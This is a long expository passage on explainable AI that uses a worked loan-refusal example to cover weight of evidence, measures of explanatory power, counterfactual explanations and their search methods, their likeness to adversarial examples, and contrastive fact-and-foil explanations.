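| Owns a home | 0.86 | 2 | 0.78 | −1.22 |

The missed payment is the strongest evidence for a refusal, because all the refused applicants have one and only a sixth of the approved applicants do. The house is the most surprising input, but it is evidence against a refusal. The model doesn't use it, so its weight of evidence comes entirely from its association with income.

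Good justified his choice of this formula by proving that, up to a constant factor, it is the only one with three properties (cited in Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*). It depends only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Together with the prior probability of the hypothesis, it determines the updated probability. The weights of separate pieces of evidence can also be added together.

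### Why Ana's weights do not add up

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal its prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. The model refuses 200 applicants and approves 1,800, so the prior odds of refusal are 1 to 9, or −3.17 bits. Adding Ana's three weights to the prior gives about −0.2 bits, which is odds of 6 to 7, or a 46% chance of refusal. However, the model refuses everyone with Ana's inputs.

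The error comes from adding the weights in the table, not from Bayes' rule. The weights can be added only if the inputs are independent of one another within each outcome group, and among the approved applicants they are not. A third of the approved applicants have a low income and a sixth have missed a payment. If these were independent, an eighteenth of the 1,800, or 100 people, would have both, and about 58 of those would own a home. In fact, the model approves nobody who has both. Adding the weights therefore counts 58 approved applicants who match Ana, when there are none, alongside the 50 refused applicants who do, and 50 out of 108 is 46%.

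The correct method is to calculate each weight among applicants who share the inputs already counted. Income comes first and keeps its weight of +1.58. Among applicants with low incomes, a quarter of both the refused and the approved own a home, so home ownership now has a weight of zero. Among applicants with low incomes who own a home, every refused applicant has missed a payment and no approved applicant has. The denominator of the ratio is therefore zero, which makes the weight of the missed payment infinite and the probability of refusal 1.

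The order in which the inputs are counted changes their shares but not the total. If the missed payment comes first, it gets +2.58 and income gets the infinite weight. If housing comes first, it gets −1.22. So the number of bits Ana's missed payment contributed depends on what the explainer had already counted.

The weight of evidence is a logarithm that becomes infinite when the evidence makes a hypothesis certain. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use this property to test methods that score how much each input matters to a prediction, some of which give different scores on every run. They hypothesize that a particular set of inputs is the important one. If the set has two inputs, they give it a prior probability of one in four. If 90% of the runs then pick exactly that set, the weight is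 4.75 bits. When the set comes from the method's own average scores, they prove that the weight grows without limit as the variation between runs shrinks to zero. A method that made the same mistake on every run would do equally well, so in that case the weight measures consistency, not accuracy.

### From weights to an explanation

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues turned the weight of evidence into a method for explaining models with many inputs and many possible predictions. They drew five principles from the literature on how people explain things, including Miller's survey. An explanation should show why the model made this prediction instead of another, and it should cover every alternative. It should also come in simple parts, use quantities that people understand, and leave out whatever matters little.

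Suppose a model has diagnosed flu from a patient's symptoms, and there are dozens of other diseases it could have chosen. The method works like this:

1. Split the possible diagnoses into a group that contains the prediction and a group that does not, for example viral and bacterial diseases.
2. Report the prior log-odds of the first group against the second.
3. Compute the weight of each symptom, or of each group of related symptoms, given those already counted.
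4. Add up the weights and show them next to the prior log-odds.
5. Discard the second group and repeat with what is left, here flu against the other viral diseases, until only the prediction remains.

If the possibilities have no natural division, the method looks for a split that has a high weight of evidence and leaves roughly half of them. A model with a thousand classes would then need about ten steps.

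Reporting the prior log-odds separately is meant to counter base-rate neglect, people's tendency to forget how common something was in the first place. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a model classifies a tumour as malignant. The prior odds count slightly against this, as do the radius and area of the cells, but their concavity and compactness count strongly in favour. A single probability of malignancy would not show which factors counted for the classification and which counted against it.

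With many inputs, an explainer might show only those whose weight is above some threshold, and Good suggested 2 as a rule of thumb. In the natural logarithms that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use, a weight of 2 means the evidence is about 7.4 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. None of the weights in Ana's table is that large, so she would see an empty chart. If each weight took account of the inputs already counted, the chart would at least show her whichever of the two decisive inputs was counted last.

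### Ten practitioners and a news classifier

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested their tool with ten machine-learning practitioners, picked at random from 41 survey respondents. On average, the ten had rated their familiarity with the weight of evidence at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 7. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they thought aloud as they used the tool to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories from 59 features, such as length and tone. Some questions were about which aspects of an article had contributed most to the prediction. Others were about why the model had not predicted certain categories, and participants could answer those precisely only with the step-by-step explanations.

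Seven of the ten participants accurately answered the questions that needed step-by-step explanations, and one participant described the steps as a "story of how the prediction was made". But seven of the ten had struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial. They spent a third of the tutorial on them, and most ended up ignoring them or using them incorrectly. They could still answer questions in the main study that depended on the priors, possibly because the tool displayed the resulting probabilities. Some participants confused a negative weight with a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers because of this.

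The study shows that practitioners can use such explanations after a fairly long lesson. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that they understood the model better than they would have with another method or no explanation. That would take a controlled experiment, such as the one Le, Miller and colleagues later ran with the weight of evidence. We also can't tell from the study how Ana would cope with log-odds. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite evidence that people's confidence tracks log-odds, but they recommend checking that the people who will receive the explanations understand them.

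### How much surprise an explanation removes

So far the refusal has been the hypothesis and the inputs the evidence. We can also reverse these roles and ask how much less surprising the refusal becomes when we learn an input. Among all applicants, a refusal has a probability of 10% and a surprisal of 3.32 bits. Among those who have missed a payment, the probability is 40% and the surprisal 1.32 bits, so the missed payment removes 2 bits. Learning that Ana owns a home adds 1.14 bits. The table shows the same changes between all applicants and the refused, where the refusal makes the missed payment 2 bits less surprising and owning a home 1.14 bits more surprising. Good defended this reduction in surprisal as a measure of explanatory power, which is how strongly a hypothesis explains a fact.

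Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, also start from the idea that a powerful explanation makes a fact less surprising. They set out conditions that any measure of this should meet. For example, a hypothesis should score higher the more it raises the probability of the fact, and adding an irrelevant detail to it should change nothing. Any two measures that meet their first four conditions put explanations in the same order, and a fifth condition, on the form of the formula, leaves only one. For a hypothesis h and a fact e, it is

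[P(h|e) − P(h|not e)] / [P(h|e) + P(h|not e)].

The result lies between −1 and 1. For Ana's refusal, the missed payment scores 0.71, the low income 0.5 and the house −0.4. Weights of evidence always give the same order, because both measures depend only on how much more common an input is among the refused than among the approved. A low income and a missed payment together score 1, the maximum, which only hypotheses that guarantee the fact can reach.

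The refusal letter, the counterexample to Salmon's account, would also score 1. Schupbach and Sprenger avoid this result by applying their measure only to hypotheses that already count as explanations. This restriction is sensible, but it means the measure can rank the causes of a refusal only after somebody has found them another way.

Even among real causes, the ranking can seem wrong. Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, consider a window that broke because a baseball you threw hit it at 65 miles an hour. They think that citing both the throw and the impact explains more than citing the impact alone. But once we know that the ball hit the window at that speed, the throw makes the breakage no more probable, so no measure of this type gives the longer explanation a higher score. Similarly, suppose that a clerk's slip put the missed payment on Ana's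 file, and that such slips account for the same share of missed payments among the refused as among the approved. "A clerk's slip put a missed payment on your file" then scores 0.71, the same as "your file shows a missed payment", though she learns of the bank's mistake only from the longer answer.

Roche and Sober raise a similar problem about causes that work against each other. Suppose smoking and asbestos each raise the risk of lung cancer, but each partly blocks the other's effect. For a patient exposed to both, the measures give a higher score to an explanation that mentions only one of them. Schupbach and Sprenger claim to capture only one familiar sense of explanatory power, and their measure seems reasonable for how much surprise a known cause removes, but these cases show that people can want more from an explanation than a reduction in surprise.

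### Choosing what the user does not expect

The probabilities in these measures can come from a population, as in the table, or from one person's beliefs. Ana's beliefs matter more to someone explaining the refusal to her. If she knows that her income counts as low, she already assigns a 25% probability to a refusal, and learning about the missed payment removes the remaining 2 bits.

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a household robot should choose its explanations in roughly this way. In one example, a robot has put a birthday cake on the patio and its owner asks why. The robot's reasons include that the cake must stay cool, that it is too big for the fridge and that it is cool outside. For each reason, the robot tracks how strongly its past interactions with the owner suggest that the owner already knows or accepts it, and it gives the reason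 with the least support. It tells an owner who knows about the fridge but not the weather that it is cool outside, and it tells another owner, who knows about the weather, that the cake is too big for the fridge.

This differs from looking for inputs that are surprising given the outcome, because the robot chooses only among facts and rules it used in its reasoning. An explainer at Ana's bank who followed the same policy would never mention her house. The proposal is so far only a design. Spillner and colleagues did not test it with users, and it relies on the robot correctly estimating what people know.

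Wang and colleagues use expectations to decide when their robot should explain itself. The robot keeps a list of the actions a user would expect to follow each action, explains any action that isn't on the list, and then adds it. Surprise was a good guide to when people wanted an explanation. The 33 participants found explanations most useful when they gave the key circumstances behind the robot's action, rating these 4.38 out of 5 on average. They rated a long account of everything the robot believed 3.88, and a statement of only its overall goal 1.59.

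### Unusual cases and rival hypotheses

Surprisal given the outcome is useful for finding cases that deserve a second look. If a program labels a picture "spider" after counting six legs, the leg count is very surprising given the label, and one of the two is probably wrong. An employee could sort the bank's refusals by surprisal and start with the 50 homeowners. Sorting this way helps only if mistakes are more common in unusual files. If clerks wrongly record missed payments as often for renters as for owners, the employee will find no more errors among these 50 than in any other 50 refusals.

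The weight of evidence is most useful when someone doesn't yet know which hypothesis is true. A doctor deciding between flu and a cold needs to know how strongly a fever favours one over the other, and a loan officer might weigh evidence about whether Ana would repay. But Ana already knows the model refused her, so evidence that it did is of little use to her.

*Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Miller and Vered, 2023) uses weight of evidence to explain a program that watches an agent and guesses where it is heading. In one example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of three goals, and its first four moves fit all three equally well. The method explains why the program settled on a goal by citing the move with the highest weight for that goal. It explains why the program rejected another goal by citing the move with the lowest weight for that goal, such as the one where the agent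 first turned away from it.

The scores are cumulative log-odds after each move, so a late move can have the highest score without having changed the odds most. Against one of the rejected goals, the first informative move raised the score from 0 to 0.28, while the last, which had the highest score, raised it only from 0.69 to 0.85. Still, Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, report that the method's explanations matched human ones in over 73% of scenarios from a puzzle game.

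### What the calculation needs

These answers all require a model of how the inputs are distributed given each outcome. The lender's rule turns inputs into a decision, but it doesn't include how many refused applicants own a home. For models like this, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose running the model on a sample of cases and estimating the distributions from its predictions. They recommend their method only where these estimates are accurate, which is hard to achieve for complex data such as images.

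When they tested such estimates, accuracy improved with more samples and declined gradually as the number of inputs grew. But both the model and the estimator in that test assumed that inputs are independent within each class, so the test could not detect the sort of error that turned Ana's certain refusal into a 46% chance. They warn that the test does not measure the effect of a wrong assumption.

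The distributions also depend on the population. Suppose the same lender opens a branch in a town where 55% of people own their homes at every level of income, and nothing else differs. Owners now make up 55% of both refused and approved applicants. If Ana applied there with the same form, the model would still refuse her for her low income and missed payment, but her house would have a surprisal of 0.86 bits given the refusal, instead of 2 bits, and a weight of evidence of zero. Conditional Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, depend on the population in a similar way. A lender that tells Ana which of her inputs are unusual, or how strongly each one points to a refusal, therefore also has to tell her which applicants it counted.

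## Counterfactual explanation: which changes of input would change the prediction

The bank can tell Ana that it would have lent her the money had her income been higher, without saying which applicants it counted. The statement is true in either town because it depends only on what the lender's rule returns for a single form. The idea behind such explanations is older than machine learning and comes from philosophers' attempts to work out when a sentence about what would have happened is true.

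### Closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 approached the problem through possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, summarise the resulting rule. "If A had been the case, B would have been" is true when B holds in all the worlds closest to ours in which A holds. In some worlds Ana earns more and everything else on her form is the same, while in others she earns more and the bank has collapsed. The worlds where the bank has collapsed are further from what actually happened, so they don't count against the claim that she would have got the loan.

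To apply this to a model, we can treat each possible form as a world and count the inputs on which two forms differ as the distance between them. The lender's three inputs allow eight forms, so there are seven ways to change Ana's.

| Change to Ana's form | Inputs changed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 | Refuse |
| Income | 1 | Approve |
| Missed payment | 1 | Approve |
| Housing and income | 2 | Approve |
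| Housing and missed payment | 2 | Approve |
| Income and missed payment | 2 | Approve |
| All three | 3 | Approve |

Changing either the income or the missed payment is enough to get the application approved, and changing the housing entry never makes a difference. On Lewis's theory, "If one entry on your form had been different, we would have approved you" is false, because the form with only the housing changed is as close to the actual form as the other two and would still be rejected. "If your income had been higher or you had not missed a payment, we would have approved you" is true.

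David Martens and Foster Provost brought a version of this idea to machine learning in 2014, by looking for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labelling it "adult". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made it widely known in 2017 with *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, which discusses automated decisions and European data protection law. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without having to understand how the model works. In their example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered them a loan if they had earned £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation identifies the input values that led the model to return one score, and other values for those inputs that would have led to a different score if the rest had stayed the same.

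Wachter and colleagues arrived at this form through the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that q explains your belief in p if you would not believe p when q is false. For example, if someone trusts a colleague only because he is a Capricorn, the colleague's birthday explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with whether he deserves it. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation of a loan model's decision can be correct even when the grounds for the decision are bad.

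### Searching for the nearest input

Anyone can check eight forms by hand. For a model with many inputs, or with inputs such as income in pounds, Wachter and colleagues set up an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual inputs, x′ is a candidate set of changed inputs, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate, and y′ is the desired score. The first term penalises candidates that miss the desired score. The second, d, is the distance between the candidate and the actual inputs. The weight λ sets how much a miss matters compared with distance. Because λ can grow without limit, any candidate that misses the desired score eventually has a larger total than one that reaches it. Among those that reach it, the nearest has the smallest total.

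The search goes like this:

1. Keep the trained model fixed and choose random starting values for x′.
2. Adjust x′ in small steps that lower the total, using the same kind of algorithm that trains neural networks.
3. Increase λ and solve again, until the score is close enough to the target.
4. Repeat from other starting values and keep the best result. The other end points can serve as alternative explanations.

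Suppose that the model scores the applicant with £30,000 by dividing income by £45,000, that the bank lends at a score of 1, and that each £10,000 of change adds 1 to the distance. With λ at 1, the total is lowest if the income stays at £30,000, because any increase would add more to the distance than it would take off the rest of the total. The best candidate is £34,875 with λ at 10, £43,988 at 100 and £44,899 at 1,000. As λ rises, the search approaches £45,000 from below, and whoever runs it decides when to stop.

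Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, then adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the median distance between people's values and the median value, so a change of £5,000 counts for less where incomes vary widely. The formula doesn't work for Ana because, on each of the lender's three inputs, more than half of the applicants share the same value. All three deviations are therefore zero, and the formula divides by zero. Counting the changed inputs, as in the table, avoids this problem.

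### Sets of inputs and importance weights

Counterfactual explanations can also be defined by removing inputs instead of looking for new values. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020), which builds on Martens and Provost's work, defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs whose removal changes the decision, when removing only part of the set does not. Ana's low income is one such set and her missed payment is another. The two together are not such a set, because removing either one is enough to change the decision.

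Fernández-Loría and colleagues remove an input by treating it as missing, which in practice often means replacing it with the average or most common value. Most applicants have a higher income than Ana and no missed payment, so replacing either entry gets her approved. Most own a home, as she does, so replacing her housing entry leaves it unchanged. This gives the right answer here, but it wouldn't for a model that refused all homeowners. Replacing "owns" with "owns" would never change a refusal, so the procedure would find no explanation for any of those homeowners. The method leaves the choice of replacement to the user, who has to choose with care.

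They use their definition to criticise explanations that give each input a weight for its importance. One popular weight is the Shapley value, which is the average amount an input raises the score when the inputs are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. In their first example, a system acts when the score F₁ + F₂ + 10F₁F₃ + 10F₂F₃ reaches 1. Each input counts as 1 when present and 0 when removed, so the score is 22 when all three are present. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, which makes the third input look the most important. But it has no effect on the decision, because it adds nothing by itself and either of the other inputs is enough to bring the score to 1.

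Computing the weights from the decision instead of the score doesn't solve the problem, as their second example shows. Applied to loans, it compares Ana's lender with a stricter one that refuses anyone with a low income or a missed payment. Ana's form has both. If we start from a form with neither and add them in each order, the low income and the missed payment each get a weight of one half at both lenders, and housing gets zero. But Ana needs to change only one of them to be approved at her own lender, and both at the stricter one. In a third example, the weights are again one half, one half and zero, but removing the input with zero weight changes the decision. That input's effect is positive in some orders and negative in others, and these effects cancel out in the average.

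Fernández-Loría and colleagues admit that the examples may seem contrived, and they don't criticize the weights for failing to do something they weren't designed to do. But the examples show that one number per input is not enough to work out what would change a decision. A single counterfactual can also mislead, by leaving out an input that the model uses. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The explanations for black students changed their race, which showed that the prediction depended on it. The explanations for white students did not mention race, though the same network made the predictions for both groups.

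### How much causal knowledge it takes

The name "counterfactual explanation" suggests the top level of Pearl's hierarchy, which, according to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), demands a fully specified causal model. Explaining the prediction of a deterministic model takes much less if we know all its inputs. Write x for the inputs on Ana's form and x′ for the altered ones. Then

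P(approve_x′ | x, refuse) = P(approve | do(x′)).

The left side belongs to Pearl's third level and the right side to the second. They are equal because the model returns f(x′) for the altered form whatever it returned for the original, so the earlier refusal adds no information. Someone who can submit any form and read the result can therefore find every counterfactual explanation of Ana's refusal without seeing the lender's code. Experiments generally cannot settle counterfactual questions, but they can here because nothing about the case is hidden or random.

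*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) defines a counterfactual explanation through an intervention on the inputs that flips the classifier's label. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that classifier researchers commonly write "perturbation" where others would write "intervention".

Wachter and colleagues also do without a causal model of how the inputs affect each other, because such models are hard to build and hard to explain to the public, and because one use of a counterfactual is to help people find errors in their data. If a clerk wrongly recorded a missed payment on Ana's file, correcting the entry would not alter her income or her housing, so it is right to change only that entry in the comparison. Changing only one entry is less obviously right when the counterfactual serves as advice about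 what to do next, since a change in somebody's life usually brings others.

The equation fails once the model involves chance. Suppose a lender's program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each application and doesn't record it. It refuses 80% of applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment, and 20% of everyone else. It refused Ana. Would it have refused her with a higher income? That depends on how the program uses the draw:

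- If it refuses the first group when the draw is below 0.8 and everyone else when it is below 0.2, then Ana's draw was below 0.8, and the chance that it was also below 0.2 is 25%.
- If it refuses everyone else when the draw is above 0.8, her draw cannot have been that high, so it would certainly have approved her.
- If it makes a separate draw for each group, her refusal says nothing about the other draw, and the chance of refusal is 20%.

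Someone who submitted a million forms to each version would see the same two refusal rates from both, so no amount of such testing would answer the question. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes more generally that counterfactual answers depend strongly on exactly how the random variables enter the model.

Hidden inputs can cause the same difficulty. Suppose Ana's lender also refuses anyone with a poor credit bureau score, which applicants never see and which 10% of them have regardless of their other inputs. The lender refused Ben, who has a higher income and a missed payment. It would still have refused him without the missed payment, because his income rules out the only other ground for refusal, so his bureau score must be poor. This is true even though the lender approves 90% of all applicants with a higher income and no missed payment. Working this out without seeing Ben's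 score requires abduction, because the score is part of what *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) calls the individual's situation, which has to stay the same in the imagined world. An employee who removes the missed payment from Ben's form and resubmits it with his bureau score still attached needs only intervention, because nobody has to infer the score.

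### Too many nearest answers

Ana has two nearest alternatives, but a prediction by a larger model can have thousands. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list all the closest worlds for 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles, models that combine many decision trees. In 428 cases the search reached its five-minute limit. In the others, the number of closest worlds ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. Lewis's theory allows ties, since it only concerns what holds in all the closest worlds, but applicants would not want to read an explanation that lists thousands of alternatives.

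Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. One of Wachter and colleagues' law students had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, and the network predicted below-average grades. With ordinary squared distance, the nearest student predicted to get average grades had an exam score of 20.6 and a grade-point average of 8.4, which is impossible. Squared distance favoured changing the grade-point average because its scale is much smaller than the exam's. With the distance Wachter and colleagues recommend, and the same network, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. They present this distance as a sensible first choice that users should adapt to the task. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds either.

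When counterfactuals tie, the usual approach is to offer several different explanations. Wachter and colleagues recommend this, partly because the person may be unable to make the nearest change. Stefanowski (2026) reports in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that even very similar methods can return quite different counterfactuals, and that no method is best on every criterion. He and his colleagues therefore run several methods on the same case and discard any counterfactual that another one beats on some criterion and matches on the rest. If too many remain, they choose the one nearest to an ideal point. This makes the choice systematic, but someone still has to decide which criteria to use.

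### Implausible inputs

In the law school data, race is recorded as 0 or 1, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with each permitted value and taking the result nearer to the original input. Combinations of values that no real person has are harder to exclude, because each value is possible on its own.

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers and described how researchers have extended the optimisation problem to deal with this. Researchers restrict the search to inputs that a person can change, which rules out advising people to become ten years younger. They also add penalties for the number of inputs changed and for distance from the training data. Some require the altered inputs to be consistent with known causal links, such as that a person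 gets older while earning a degree. The result may be further from the original input than the nearest counterfactual, but it describes somebody who could exist. Ana's two nearest alternatives already meet that standard, since the lender's applicants include 225 homeowners with a higher income and a missed payment, and 150 with a low income and no missed payment.

These additions suit advice better than inspection. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race has to change race, an input that the first restriction excludes. The criteria also conflict, as Stefanowski points out, so a method that does better on one often does worse on another.

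### The likeness to adversarial examples

Since 2014, researchers have been solving almost the same optimisation problem to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. For instance, changes too faint to see can make a network confidently mislabel a photograph. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) shows that the formal definitions of counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples coincide, since both describe the input nearest to the original that the model puts in a different class. It is therefore puzzling that we consider a counterfactual an explanation but an adversarial example a malfunction.

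Wachter and colleagues had noticed the likeness between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, but argued that the two differ in two ways. They said that adversarial methods use unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many inputs, and that the altered images are not really possible because they fall just outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both arguments. In one well-known experiment, changing a single pixel, the sparsest possible change, was enough in most cases to make a network misclassify an image. Adversarial images also still cause misclassification after they are printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so they are possible.

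Their own answer is that explanations need inputs that mean something to people. Ana knows what an income is and can judge whether it should matter to a lender, but she can't judge whether the brightness of one pixel should matter. This explains why the same calculation helps with a loan and not with a photograph. It doesn't fully separate the two categories, because people can also fool a model through meaningful inputs, such as a forged payslip.

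Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, instead argues that adversarial examples are counterfactual explanations that change the prediction without changing the target. If Ana forges a higher income, the model approves her but her chance of repaying stays the same, whereas if she really earns more, that chance may rise too. The altered form is the same in both cases, and so is the statement that the model would have approved it. Even the single-pixel change gives a true counterfactual about what the model does, so counterfactual explanations can be true despite their likeness to adversarial examples. But the likeness shows that a true explanation may be useless to the person who receives it, or useful mainly to a cheat.

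### Which change to mention

An explainer at the bank can truthfully tell Ana about her income or about her missed payment. Studies of which events people mentally undo suggest which explanation she would find more natural. Kahneman and Tversky's participants tended to undo whatever was unusual on the day of the car accident. Miller's survey also describes an experiment by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious. She later died. He had been delayed by his own decision to stop at a bar and by three events outside his control, such as heavy traffic. Participants overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. In another experiment, participants were more inclined to undo free choices than choices partly forced by circumstances.

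Both findings favour the missed payment. It is less common among applicants than a low income, and people usually have more control over paying a bill on time than over their salary. If she forgot to pay, she would probably think "if only I had paid that bill" herself.

But the participants were looking back on a tragedy, and Ana may be looking ahead to her next application. She could once have paid last year's bill on time, but she can't change that now, whereas she may be able to raise her income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues handle this by rating how hard each input is to change, up to practically impossible, and searching for the easiest changes first. In their example, a system warns a man that he has a high risk of heart attack. A list of habits to change would be more useful to him than being told that the system would not have warned a woman, even if that is true. If Ana instead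 suspects a mistake in her file, the explanation should mention the missed payment, because she can check it. The experiments therefore help predict which explanation will seem natural, but the choice should depend first on what she wants to do with it.

### Guarantees and their limits

Three papers from 2026 examine what any method of this kind can achieve. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, write down nine properties that one might want and prove which combinations are impossible. By their first theorem, for example, no method can meet these three demands for every classifier:

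- It always gives an answer.
- The answer picks out some of the values that the case actually has.
- Changing all of those values changes the decision, whatever the new values are.

One of their own examples shows why. A program recommends the beach on hot days. It recommends the mountains if the weather is mild and a friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it recommends the cinema. Today it is freezing and she likes reading, so the program recommends the cinema. Changing the temperature doesn't guarantee a different result, since the result is still the cinema if the day is mild. Changing her hobby doesn't guarantee one either, since the result is still the cinema if she likes climbing and it is freezing. Even changing both can fail, because the result is the cinema if she likes skiing and the day is mild. No part of the input meets the third demand, so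 the method must either give no explanation or relax one of the other demands.

Ana's form can't cause this problem, because each yes-or-no entry can change in only one way. For other inputs, Amgoud and Cooper find that almost all existing methods give only the weakest guarantee, which is that the new values they propose would change the decision in this one case if everything else stayed the same.

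Finding the best answer can also take impractically long. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) study Wachter and colleagues' problem with a fixed λ and yes-or-no inputs. Their first theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm for neural networks with n nodes and one hidden layer can guarantee a solution whose total is within even an astronomical factor of the lowest possible, namely 2^p(n) for any chosen polynomial p(n).

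The proof translates hard logic puzzles into networks, so the theorem concerns the worst case. Finding the closest counterfactual may be much easier for a network that a bank has trained on real applicants. Fast exact methods exist for some simple models, such as single decision trees. Artelt and colleagues conclude that it may be reasonable to look for a good enough counterfactual instead of the closest one.

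Ignatiev and colleagues also drop the requirement of a closest world, but they keep a guarantee. They start with a minimal set of inputs whose change can flip the prediction, and one altered form on which it does. They then look for a minimal set of entries on the altered form that includes the changed ones and is enough to determine the new prediction. They prove that making the same changes to any form that has the set's other entries produces the new prediction, whatever the rest of the form contains.

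Suppose Carl applies to the stricter lender with a low income, no missed payments and a home of his own. The explanation is that the lender would approve him with a higher income as long as he has no missed payments, whether he owns or rents. Ana's lender would approve her with a higher income regardless of her other entries, so her explanation needs no such condition. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) likewise argues that a counterfactual explanation should state what it assumes will stay fixed, to avoid misunderstandings.

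Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on 3,755 predictions by small neural networks. It took 0.31 seconds on average and changed about two inputs. Wachter and colleagues' method failed to find a valid counterfactual in about 11% of cases. In the rest it changed about 20 inputs on average, even though Wachter and colleagues chose their distance measure partly to keep that number low. The comparison is a little unfair, because their method minimises the total amount of change, and even a tiny adjustment counts as a changed input. The guarantee also makes Ignatiev and colleagues' explanations longer, because they must list, on average, about 20 further entries that have to stay as they are. The largest network had only 1,121 parameters, so the times are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a large one.

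## Fact and foil: explaining why one outcome rather than another

When Ana asks why the model refused her a loan, the refusal is the fact, the outcome that occurred, and getting the loan is the foil, the outcome she expected instead. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this outcome rather than that one?" by citing a difference between the two cases. It is much like a counterfactual explanation, but the foil also helps determine which of the many possible changes are worth mentioning.

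### Changed causes and changed outcomes

Some authors call the foil the "counterfactual case". This is confusing because a counterfactual explanation also involves imagining different inputs. Miller's survey uses "counterfactual" only for the changed cause and "foil" for the changed outcome. For Ana, the changed cause might be a higher income on her form, and the changed outcome is an approval. The two don't match one to one, since six of the seven ways to alter Ana's form lead to her single foil. Miller's later paper on contrastive explanation is less strict and calls any question with a hypothetical foil a "counterfactual question".

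That paper illustrates how the foil affects the answer with a program that correctly labels a picture of a crow. If someone asks why it chose that label, a good answer might list the bird's beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. If they ask why the program chose "crow" instead of "magpie", most of that list is useless, because magpies also have beaks, feathers, wings and feet. A better answer is that a magpie would have some white colouring. If the foil were a bat, the beak and feathers would be worth mentioning, but the wings would not.

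In *Making a Difference*, Lipton discusses a famine in India. A local peasant attributes it to a drought, while an official of the World Health Organization attributes it to the government's failure to store enough food. The two explanations can both be correct. The drought may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves may explain why there was one in India rather than in other countries.

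Miller sees two advantages in contrastive questions. The foil shows the explainer what the questioner doesn't understand, and the explainer can often answer without knowing all the causes. If we know only that the animal in a picture has four wings, we can explain why the arthropod program labelled it a bee rather than a fly, because flies have two wings. We can't fully explain the label "bee", since it also depends on the animal's legs, eyes and stinger.

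Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people look for such differences. In a category-learning study that Miller cites, Chin-Parker and Cantelon (2017) asked participants either to describe items from two categories or to explain why the items belonged to their categories. The experimenters varied how much the categories had in common. Explaining directed participants towards the features that distinguished the categories, although nobody had asked them a "rather than" question. The study concerns what people learn by producing explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about which explanations they would want from a bank.

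### Temple, Lewis and Lipton

Lewis holds in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causal history of a car crash includes an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, but also the birth of the driver's grandmother. A foil narrows down which of these causes to cite, though philosophers have disagreed about how.

Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" is not a special kind of question. Anyone who asks it assumes that P happened and Q did not, so it is equivalent to "why P and not Q?", an ordinary why-question about the two facts together. When P and Q exclude each other, one can answer it by explaining P and then pointing out that P ruled out Q.

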